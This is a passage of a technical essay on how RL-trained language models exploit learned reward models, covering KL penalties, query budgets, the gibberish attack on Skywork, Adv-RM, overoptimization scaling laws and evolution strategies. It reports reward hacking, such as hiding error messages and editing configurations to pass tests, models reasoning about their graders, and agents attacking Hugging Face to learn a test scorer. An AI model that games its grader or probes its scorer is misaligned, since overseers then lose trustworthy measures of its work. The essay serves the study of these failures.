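A developer may prefer to cap the total KL divergence instead of pricing it, but the cap applies to an average over all responses. Suppose a policy writes a one-in-a-million response 1% of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the starting model. With *p* for the old probability of that response and *q* for the new one, the divergence is

*q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ) ≈ 0.08*

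in natural-logarithm units, called nats. The response has become 10,000 times more common at very little cost.

We can judge how small 0.08 nats is by comparing it with best-of-*n* sampling. In this method, the starting policy writes *n* responses, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the best one. Let *u* be the share of the starting policy's responses that score below the one kept. If there are no ties, best-of-*n* is *n uⁿ⁻¹* times as likely as the starting policy to produce that response. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio:

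*log n + (n − 1) E[ log u ] = log n − (n − 1)/n*

The last step holds because *log u* averages *−1/n* for the best of *n* samples. With ties, the formula gives an upper bound.

Picking the better of two responses therefore has a divergence of up to 0.19 nats, more than twice that of the policy above. Picking the best of 64 has a divergence of at most 3.2 nats, and the best of a million at most 12.8. A million samples have a 63% chance of including any particular one-in-a-million response. Over 1,000 tokens, 12.8 nats averages only about 0.013 per token, so a policy can move to very unusual responses while its average divergence per token remains small.

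The KL divergence also measures how probable a text was under the starting model, not how good it is. Repetitive text can be both bad and probable, since a language model often assigns a high probability to a phrase that the text has already repeated several times. Earlier, attackers who optimized for probability found adversarial images to which a generative model assigned a higher probability than it did to real ones.

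Some errors look ordinary. According to audits in *MiMo-V2.6*, models trained only to pass software tests increasingly hid error messages, relaxed checks on their inputs and changed configuration files to suit the test. A penalty on unusual text would do little to prevent this, because plenty of human code does the same things.

In practice, the KL penalty can be very weak. *DeepSeek-R1* used a coefficient of 0.001. GRPO expresses scores in standard deviations of the group, so by the paper's formula, an improvement of one standard deviation would offset a divergence of 1,000 nats. *DeepSeek-R1* also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty never measured the total distance from the original model. The training objective in *MiMo-V2.6* contains no KL term. It ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much since the policy generated them, which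 limits individual updates but not overall drift.

A policy has no original response to stay close to, so it can even write responses outside the range of lengths on which the reward model trained. DeepSeek's reward models trained on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, but the policy could apparently write up to 32,768. The safety reward model took the whole response as input, though it had no direct training in scoring responses longer than 8,192 tokens.

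That freedom can make an optimizer slower to find the reward model's errors. An image attacker must keep the apple recognizable, so every success is a mistake by the classifier. A policy can also raise its score by writing better responses, and when those are easier to find than the errors, training will find them first.

### Exploits that survive sampling

The smoothing described earlier also affects which errors the policy learns to exploit, because training raises the average score of the policy's samples.

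Suppose two exploits are each 100 tokens long. One earns 10 points as an exact string but nothing if a single token changes. The other earns 6 points in any of its thousands of variations. If the policy writes each token of the exact string with probability 0.99, it gets the whole string right only 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). It then averages 3.7 points, so training favours the exploit worth 6.

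But a policy can become less random as it trains. If it produces each correct token with probability 0.999, it gets the exact string right 90% of the time and scores about 9 on average, so the fragile exploit becomes the better choice. Measures that keep outputs varied, like those in Xiaomi's run, therefore tend to favour exploits that cover a wide range of responses.

Wide exploits may take more queries to find, as the experiment on rotated images suggested, but they are also more harmful. Users sample from the finished policy, so they will often see an exploit that kept working when outputs were sampled in training, but they may never see an error that occurs only at one exact string.

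Zhang and colleagues found durable exploits, which worked from one response to the next rather than depending on a single lucky string. They sampled eight responses to each test prompt from their strongest attack policy. The lowest of the eight scored 42.8 on average and the highest 44.5, compared with 17.5 for the reference answers.

### How many responses training scores

The targeted NES attack by Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 queries. A common training setup samples 8 responses to each of 64 prompts per update, which makes 512 reward model queries, so training matches the attack's query count in about 23 updates. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) used 768 responses per update, which would match it in about 15 updates.

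Whole training runs are much longer. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trains models to use a search tool, reports a total of 640,000 responses. The other totals in the table are the published batch sizes multiplied by the number of steps.

| Run | Responses per step | Steps | Total | Multiple of 11,550 | What determined the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in *DeepSeek-R1* | 512 | 10,400 | 5,324,800 | 461 | Rules that check answers and format |
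| End of the second stage, in *DeepSeek-R1* | 512 | 400 | 204,800 | 18 | Rules and reward models |
| *Knowing When to Ask* | 1,280 | 500 | 640,000 | 55 | An exact match with the right answer |
| *What RL Brings to Reasoning* | 1,024 | 460 | 471,040 | 41 | Correctness of mathematics answers |
| *MiMo-V2.6*, 30 steps shown in its timeline | 25,088 | 30 | 752,640 | 65 | Mostly tests, with AI graders |

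In Xiaomi's run, a single training step used more than twice as many responses as a typical targeted image attack uses queries. The number of responses scored was even higher, because the developers discarded groups in which every response passed or every response failed.

These totals suggest that training runs long enough to find a reward model's errors, but most of the runs used programs, not a reward model, to check answers. In the exception, DeepSeek used reward models only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on their scores could lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises without the responses getting better. If each of those steps used 512 responses, as in the first stage, the policy was trained on fewer than 205,000 reward-model scores, because rules scored the reasoning problems in each batch.

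*DeepSeek-R1* gives a similar reason for not using reward models on reasoning tasks at all. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, says that reward models in this recipe serve to polish the model, and that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models follow the same pattern.

The comparison with 11,550 queries also makes the policy look like a somewhat stronger attacker than it is, because an image attack uses all its queries on one picture. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through its questions 1.6 times with 16 responses each time, or only about 26 responses per question. This small number matters mainly for errors that occur on only one question.

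An image attack also stops as soon as the label changes, whereas training keeps reinforcing an exploit as long as some responses score higher than others.

Longer responses may reduce these query budgets in future. The responses in *MiMo-V2.6* averaged roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, and training the larger model by reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million. Grading accounted for 12.7% of that, and most of the rest went about equally to generating the responses and updating the weights. In such runs, the number of queries depends mainly on how many responses the developer can afford to generate.

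### What the policy already knows

A policy and a reward model often come from the same pretrained network, or from closely related ones. DeepSeek's reward model for helpfulness has the same architecture as the policy, plus an output layer for the score. It was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family as the policy.

Training a policy that shares pretraining with the reward model resembles an image attack with a surrogate model, except that policy gradient never uses a surrogate's input gradient. If shared pretraining helps the attack, the more likely reason is that the policy already represents the features the reward model responds to, so a small change to the policy's weights can make those features more common. Shared pretraining could also make the reward model's errors harder to find, if the reward model is most accurate on the kinds of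 text that models in its family tend to produce.

An attack doesn't require the policy and the reward model to come from the same model family. Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen policy against a Llama reward model and a Llama policy against a Qwen reward model. In both cases, almost 98% of the responses outscored the reference answers.

The ability to reason is probably a bigger advantage. A response with a one-in-a-million chance of being produced at random can be quite likely when the policy first reasons about what the grader checks. This makes rare responses much less of a problem, because a policy that reasons its way to an exploit doesn't need to reach it through a series of slightly better responses.

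*MiMo-V2.6* describes a model that had to correct software documentation. The model reasoned that the problem was "likely fixed in later versions" and then looked up which versions existed, instead of working out the correction itself. If copying an existing fix earns full marks, training will reinforce both the copying and the reasoning that led to it, and that reasoning can work on other tasks.

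Training may also make models think about their graders more often. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive points in its reinforcement learning. Reasoning about how the test works, which the paper calls metagaming, became more common as training went on. It was rare for a version to recognize that a test was about its preferences and then deliberately choose against the stated grader. This is consistent with models learning to do what a grader rewards, although a model might also follow the grader simply because the prompt describes what it rewards.

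Capable models may go to great lengths to learn about a scorer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They were partly wrong about the scorer and spent much of their effort preparing for a check that OpenAI apparently hadn't included.

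This shows that a model can gather information about its scorer in ways that counting queries would miss. It isn't evidence about training against a reward model, because it happened in an evaluation with an automatic scorer. A policy that writes single responses in training can't investigate its reward model like this, but an agent with tools might.

### Refreshing the reward model

So far, the reward model has stayed fixed, but some defenders of RLHF reply that a developer can collect human judgements of the policy's latest responses, retrain the reward model on them and continue. If the policy has started writing gibberish, people will rate the gibberish poorly and the next reward model will give it a lower score. The reward model then needs to be accurate only for the responses that the current policy tends to write, and only until the next round of labels. On this view, a weakness to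 adversarial inputs just means that developers need more labels.

The arithmetic partly supports this. If an exploit appears in 1% of responses, people who check 300 random responses have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If its share doubles every 10 updates, it would take about 60 updates to grow from 1% to more than half. At 512 responses per update, the policy would write about 31,000 responses in that time. Labeling a few hundred responses at the right moment could therefore reveal the exploit before it appears in most of them.

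Removing an exploit is harder than detecting it, though. Those 300 labels would contain only about three examples of the exploit, compared with 66,000 pairs in a dataset the size of DeepSeek's. The developer can find more examples once people can recognize the exploit, but what matters most is how much the reward model learns from each one. Refreshing works well if a few examples teach it to reject gibberish in general. But if it learns to reject only those particular strings, the policy can switch to another variation, and the number of labels required could become enormous.

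Training KataGo on one version of the ring strategy didn't reliably protect it against the next, which points towards the less hopeful answer. Human judgements of text may generalize better, since a language model starts with much more knowledge about what people consider a good answer. But adversarial training of image classifiers also leaves many errors, even though it uses far more examples than people could label by hand.

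Refreshing a reward model by retraining it also takes substantial computing resources and complicates the training process, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek instead limited the number of steps that used reward-model scores, which is another way to stop optimizing against the reward model before its scores become unreliable.

Xiaomi's developers did something close to refreshing, but with AI auditors instead of people. Before training, an AI agent searched the tasks for ways to cheat. The developers fixed what it found and repeated the search until it found nothing more. They kept auditing during training, because the policy might discover other shortcuts, and gave no reward for confirmed cheating. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that confirmed cases stayed below 2% of responses throughout training. This suggests that repeated correction can keep exploitation under control in a large run. But 2% of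 the responses in a step is still about 500, and the figure excludes any cheating that the grader, also a language model, missed.

The policy has already trained on the bad scores by the time anyone corrects them. New labels can push it away from the exploit, but it might learn to hide the behaviour from raters instead of giving it up. A developer could avoid this by returning to a copy of the policy from before the exploit appeared and repeating the training with the corrected reward model. That would take more computing, and it would still depend on raters noticing the error. They would easily spot a gibberish summary, but might miss a fluent one that gets the quarrel wrong.

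## Experiments in which score-only training met a learned reward

Zhang and colleagues showed that a policy gradient can find a reward model's errors from scores alone. Their policy learned to produce gibberish that a leading reward model scored far above GPT-5's answers. Experiments closer to ordinary training had more mixed results.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Zhang and colleagues attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. They trained the attack policy with GRPO and switched off the KL penalty.

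A language model starts out writing fluent text, so its search would normally begin there. To make it begin among gibberish, they put a fixed substitution between the policy and the reward model. In the paper's current version, each query works like this:

1. The policy writes a response, which the computer stores as a list of token numbers.
2. A fixed table replaces each number with another.
3. The reward model's tokenizer, which converts between text and token numbers, turns the new list into text.
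4. The reward model scores this text as an answer to the original prompt.
5. GRPO uses the score to update the probabilities of the tokens that the policy originally wrote.

The experiments used two tables. The first is a random permutation, which shuffles the whole vocabulary except for special tokens. The second, called identity mapping, leaves the token numbers unchanged but pairs a policy from one model family with a reward model from another. The two families number their tokens differently, so the same numbers decode to different text.

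The training set contained 10,000 prompts from real users. Each update used 64 prompts, with eight responses per prompt of up to 2,048 tokens each. One pass through the prompts therefore takes 80,000 queries, about seven times the median for the targeted NES attack on images. The table shows the results on 100 other prompts, again with eight responses per prompt. The last column gives the share of responses that outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

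| Reward model | Responses | Mean score | Beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama version | GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – |
| Skywork, Llama version | Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Skywork, Llama version | Random permutation, before training | −18.15 | 1.1% |
| Skywork, Llama version | Random permutation, after training | +43.78 | 100% |
| Skywork, Llama version | Identity mapping, after training | +33.64 | 97.6% |
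| Skywork, Qwen version | GPT-5's answers | +8.12 | – |
| Skywork, Qwen version | Random tokens | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen version | Random permutation, after training | +14.81 | 92.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen version | Identity mapping, after training | +16.86 | 97.9% |

The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so ratios between scores mean little, including the paper's description of +33.64 as nearly double GPT-5's score. Differences are more informative. On the Llama version, GPT-5's answers scored about 21 points above random tokens, and the best attack scored about 47 points above.

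The low scores for random tokens show that the reward model doesn't simply give high scores to unfamiliar text. The substitution itself didn't produce the high scores either, because the permuted responses scored even lower than random tokens before training. The policy gradient must therefore have found the errors.

The permutation also removed most of the advantage a policy gets from knowing the language. If the policy writes "dog", the reward model receives an unrelated word or fragment. The policy can still control which tokens it repeats and in what order, but it has to learn from the scores which ones help.

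One test prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The trained policy's response repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule", mixed with punctuation and fragments of several languages. It scored +43.75, while GPT-5's story scored +30.63.

Zhang and colleagues also truncated the identity-mapping responses to see where the high scores came from. The average score was negative for very short pieces, about +7 at 1,792 tokens, and above +30 at the full 2,048 tokens. They conclude that the exploit depends on length. However, truncating a response also removes its ending, so something specific in the last 256 tokens could be responsible. Scoring only the last part of each response would help separate the two explanations.

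These experiments are strong evidence that lack of gradient access doesn't protect a reward model, but much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF would end in gibberish, because the attack started from gibberish. Its policy had an average starting score of −18, so it could gain from almost any improvement. A policy that writes readable answers probably starts with a much higher score, and slightly scrambling an answer would probably lower its score. The policy might have to write these lower-scoring answers before it could reach high-scoring gibberish, and a policy gradient tends to steer away from them.

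Turning on the KL penalty wouldn't have made the experiment a good test of ordinary training either. The penalty would have kept the policy close to its starting model, whose text already reached the reward model in scrambled form.

### Attacks without the substitution

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* describes an attack called Adv-RM, in which the reward model scores the policy's text as written. The policy starts as an ordinary chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training it only to get a high score might just make it write better answers, so the attack also uses a second reward model to identify bad ones. With *R₁* for the target's score and *R₂* for the second model's score, the policy's reward is

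*R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T, and otherwise R₁ − C*

The threshold *T* is the target's average score for the starting model's responses to the same prompt. The constant *C* is large enough that a response below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it. In the experiments, *λ* was between 8 and 12, so a low score from the second model counted for far more than a further increase in the target's score.

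The optimizer still uses no reward-model gradients, but it gets two scores per response and is explicitly rewarded for finding errors. Both were important. In a synthetic test where a larger reward model stood in for human judgement, the complete method succeeded on 93% of training prompts by a strict standard. Success fell to 16% when the two reward models had equal weight and to zero when the threshold was removed.

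The experimenters then attacked three well-known reward models and asked people to compare the responses. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored one response higher and the human judges preferred the other. The table compares Adv-RM with two simpler methods.

| Target | Adv-RM | Extended ordinary training | Replacing words with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
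| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | 18% |

The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 340B model to responses without punctuation, and the 70B model to long responses with gibberish in the middle. A policy that starts with fluent English can therefore learn to write partial gibberish even without a substitution table, at least when its reward encourages it to look for errors.

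People noticed these errors more reliably than some AI judges did. For the 70B model, the success rate was 83% according to people, 71% according to DeepSeek-R1 and 24% according to Llama 405B. The AI judges faced a stricter test, because they had to make the same choice with the two responses in either order. Still, a language model used to grade a policy's responses may miss many of the reward model's errors.

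The column for extended ordinary training is the best evidence here for the more hopeful view. The experimenters trained this policy for three times as many steps as gave the best results, which meant 240 steps against the real reward models. If each step used 64 prompts and four responses per prompt, as the attack runs appear to have done, that is about 61,000 queries, several times what a targeted image attack typically needs. Yet in the synthetic test, the policy often wrote good answers with minor quirks such as excessive formatting. Ordinary training may therefore miss glaring errors even when it has enough queries to find them.

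To repair a reward model, the experimenters added about 1,000 pairs to its training data. In each pair, an ordinary response counted as better than an adversarial one, so no one had to label the pairs. They trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. But in the synthetic test their best performance was only slightly better, so the main benefit was that training could run longer without doing harm. Adding many more adversarial pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, against 224 for ordinary RLHF.

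Retraining worked better here than in the Go experiments, since relatively few examples stopped the attack. But the later rounds used the same kind of attack, which searches for responses on which two reward models disagree, so it won't find a mistake that both models make. Zhang and colleagues suggest training reward models on the gibberish from their experiments too, but they didn't test this.

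### How ordinary training goes wrong

Over-optimization is continuing to train after a higher reward-model score has stopped bringing better outputs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized against a smaller reward model and used the gold model to check whether the responses had improved.

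The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Write *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For training by reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

*R(d) = d (α − β log d)*

and for best-of-*n* sampling it followed

*R(d) = d (α − βd)*

The constants *α* and *β* differ between the two methods. Roughly, *α* measures how quickly the responses improve at first, and *β* measures how much the reward model's errors worsen them later.

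The best place to stop is where the slope is zero. For reinforcement learning, this is at *d = exp(α/β − 1)*. If the formula continued to hold, the whole improvement would disappear at *e* times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. For best-of-*n*, the peak is at *d = α/(2β)*, and the improvement would disappear at four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to *d = 0*, where its slope is infinite.

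Best-of-*n* only picks from the starting policy's own responses, so a falling gold score means that the reward model also makes errors on fairly ordinary text, not just on gibberish. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-*n* curve to data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and the curve correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

Larger reward models were harder to over-optimize. Using a larger policy didn't make over-optimization noticeably worse, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights reached their peak at almost the same KL divergence. But Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, both from the GPT-3 series, and they warn that their curves may not apply to models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model. Models that reason about their graders, like those described earlier, could behave differently.

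The same formula gives an estimate of how much a developer gains by refreshing the reward model. Suppose training covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

*k · (d/k) (α − β log(d/k)) = d (α − β log d + β log k)*

Refreshing therefore adds *βd log k*. Going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each further gain of that size requires doubling the number of reward models. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of stages.

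### What the KL penalty changes

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, it had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the smaller reward model's score but did not improve the gold score. They caution that these results could depend on the training settings.

Later experiments suggest that the KL penalty is more useful. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested it against a method that encourages varied outputs but doesn't compare the policy with its starting model. With a model of 2.8 billion weights, this method over-optimized quickly unless the learning rate was at least ten times lower. Training with the KL penalty stayed stable at the higher rate, though it was sensitive to the size of the penalty.

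This doesn't contradict the earlier result. A penalty can conveniently slow or stop the policy's drift without making a given amount of drift any safer. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a policy that stays within a KL limit is still maximizing the same faulty score.

The choice of reference model also matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested periodically replacing the reference with the current policy, much as DeepSeek did. This worked better than weakening the penalty, either from the start or gradually during training. According to the paper, each reset keeps the policy close to a region where the reward model was still accurate. Resetting would only help if the policy hadn't already started to exploit an error by then.

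### How much more human data would help

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how the amount of preference data affects the best achievable result. In their theory, the average improvement in true quality can't exceed

*σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of quality among responses, *K* is the allowed KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data and *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

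The data term comes from a counting argument. A set of *M* comparisons involves at most *2M* responses, of which about *2pM* are relevant to the prompt. With only this information, no one could do better than pick the best of the relevant responses. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of *n* responses is at most about *σ√(2 log n)* above average.

Because of the logarithm, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the data limit by only 37% when *p* = 1. At 300,000 comparisons, increasing the KL divergence beyond about 13 nats, roughly the divergence of picking the best of a million responses, can't raise the limit any further. A smaller *p* would lower this threshold.

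The theory assumes that comparing two responses gives no information about a third, but real reward models generalize, so its predictions are more convincing where experiments support them. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion weights as the gold standard and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on its labels. As they increased the number of comparisons *M* from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score rose in line with the square root of log *M*.

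For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on the square root of *M*. A curve based on log *M* itself explained 99.0%, so that experiment doesn't show which of the two logarithmic curves is better. On either curve, each further improvement takes many times more data.

Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed set of 8,192 per prompt instead of training a policy, so their method could only return responses the starting model had already produced. Training can move a policy much further from the starting model, where the reward model may make different mistakes.

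### Image generators trained on a learned score

Image generation could provide a cleaner test of how much gradient access helps. Pixels are continuous, so a developer can backpropagate from some reward models through the finished image into the generator's weights, as DRaFT and AlignProp do. A policy gradient can optimize the same reward using only its scores.

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), a policy-gradient method. DDPO treats each denoising step of a diffusion model as an action drawn from a Gaussian, so each action's probability is easy to calculate. The rest of the calculation is the same as for a language model, with denoising steps in place of tokens.

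The experiments used several kinds of reward:

- **File size.** The reward was higher for images that compressed well or, in a separate run, for images that compressed badly.
- **Aesthetic quality.** The reward came from a model trained on 176,000 human ratings, so this run was a form of RLHF.
- **Agreement with the prompt.** A vision-language model called LLaVA described each image in words, and the reward measured how closely its description matched the prompt.

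Of these, the aesthetic model is the natural choice for comparing score-only access with gradient access, because it applies a linear formula to another neural network's output and so has an ordinary input gradient. LLaVA's written description blocks the gradient, just as a language model's tokens do.

For the same number of reward queries, DDPO achieved higher rewards than a method that fine-tunes the generator on its own images and gives more weight to the high-scoring ones. Neither method uses the reward's gradient, so the comparison shows that policy gradient is a good way to use scores, but not how many fewer queries would be needed with the gradient.

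In the agreement experiment, training also reached outputs that the starting model almost never produced. At first, the generator never succeeded with some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Black and colleagues say that training on this prompt alone would probably not have helped, because there would have been no successes to reinforce. But the generator was also learning from prompts with other animals and activities, and the improvement carried over to this one. A reward model's errors could spread in the same way, from prompts where they are easy to find to prompts where they are rare.

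Training changed the images in ways no one had requested. The aesthetic reward turned realistic pictures into artistic drawings, and the agreement reward made nearly all pictures more cartoon-like. Black and colleagues suggest that the original training data may have shown animals doing human activities mostly in cartoons, or that LLaVA may recognize simple cartoons more easily, in which case the policy would be adapting to a quirk of its scorer.

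It's unclear whether these changes count as errors. The highest-rated images in the aesthetic data were mostly artwork, so the raters might prefer the drawings. Black and colleagues chose not to study over-optimization, and the rising scores aren't enough to tell without separate human ratings.

### Evolution strategies against GRPO

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) found that searching a language model's weights directly could work with only 30 altered copies of the model per update, although the estimates discussed earlier suggested it might need an enormous number of samples. Its evolution strategy standardized the copies' rewards the way GRPO standardizes the scores in a group. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), which also compared an evolution strategy with GRPO, used the same standardization.

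Qiu, Gan and colleagues tested seven models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for the better GRPO setting and 17.9 for PPO. All the methods evaluated the same number of training examples, but in most cases the evolution strategy needed less than 20% of them to match the final accuracy of the reinforcement-learning methods.

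This is further evidence that a score-only optimizer can adjust billions of weights with few queries. It provides little evidence about reward-model errors, because a program checked the answers.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues also claim that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions briefly. The reward depended only on how close the response's length was to that of a short correct answer, so nonsense of the right length would earn the full reward. The averages in the table come from four runs at each setting and exclude models that had learned to write nonsense.

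| Method | KL penalty | Mean reward | KL divergence | Nonsense in some runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 0.867 | 0.861 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | No |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | No |
| Evolution strategy, less noise | None | 0.889 | 0.274 | No |
| Evolution strategy, more noise | None | 0.919 | 0.813 | No |

The evolution strategy never produced nonsense, even without a penalty, and it usually changed the model less than GRPO did for a similar reward. But GRPO's KL figures are hard to interpret because they exclude the failed runs. Its divergence was lowest with no penalty, perhaps because the excluded runs had changed the model most.

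The proposed explanation is that an evolution strategy looks for a whole neighbourhood of weights that score well. An exploit that works only at one exact setting of the weights fails in most of the altered copies, so it adds little to the average score. GRPO also averages over many responses, so the paper overstates the contrast when it describes reinforcement learning as optimizing a single solution. Both methods favour exploits that survive noise, which is in the weights for an evolution strategy and in the choice of tokens for GRPO.

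During training, the evolution strategy always chose the most likely token, whereas GRPO sampled from the model's probabilities. Sampling occasionally produces an odd symbol, which GRPO can reinforce if it improves the score. The evolution strategy's lower rate of nonsense might therefore come partly from how it chose tokens, and not only from adding noise to the weights.

Most importantly for this comparison, the reward was a length formula, not a learned reward model. Some of the errors that Adv-RM found, such as a high score for any response without punctuation, seem broad enough that a policy would still exploit them after small changes to its weights, so there is no obvious reason why training with an evolution strategy would steer the policy away from them.
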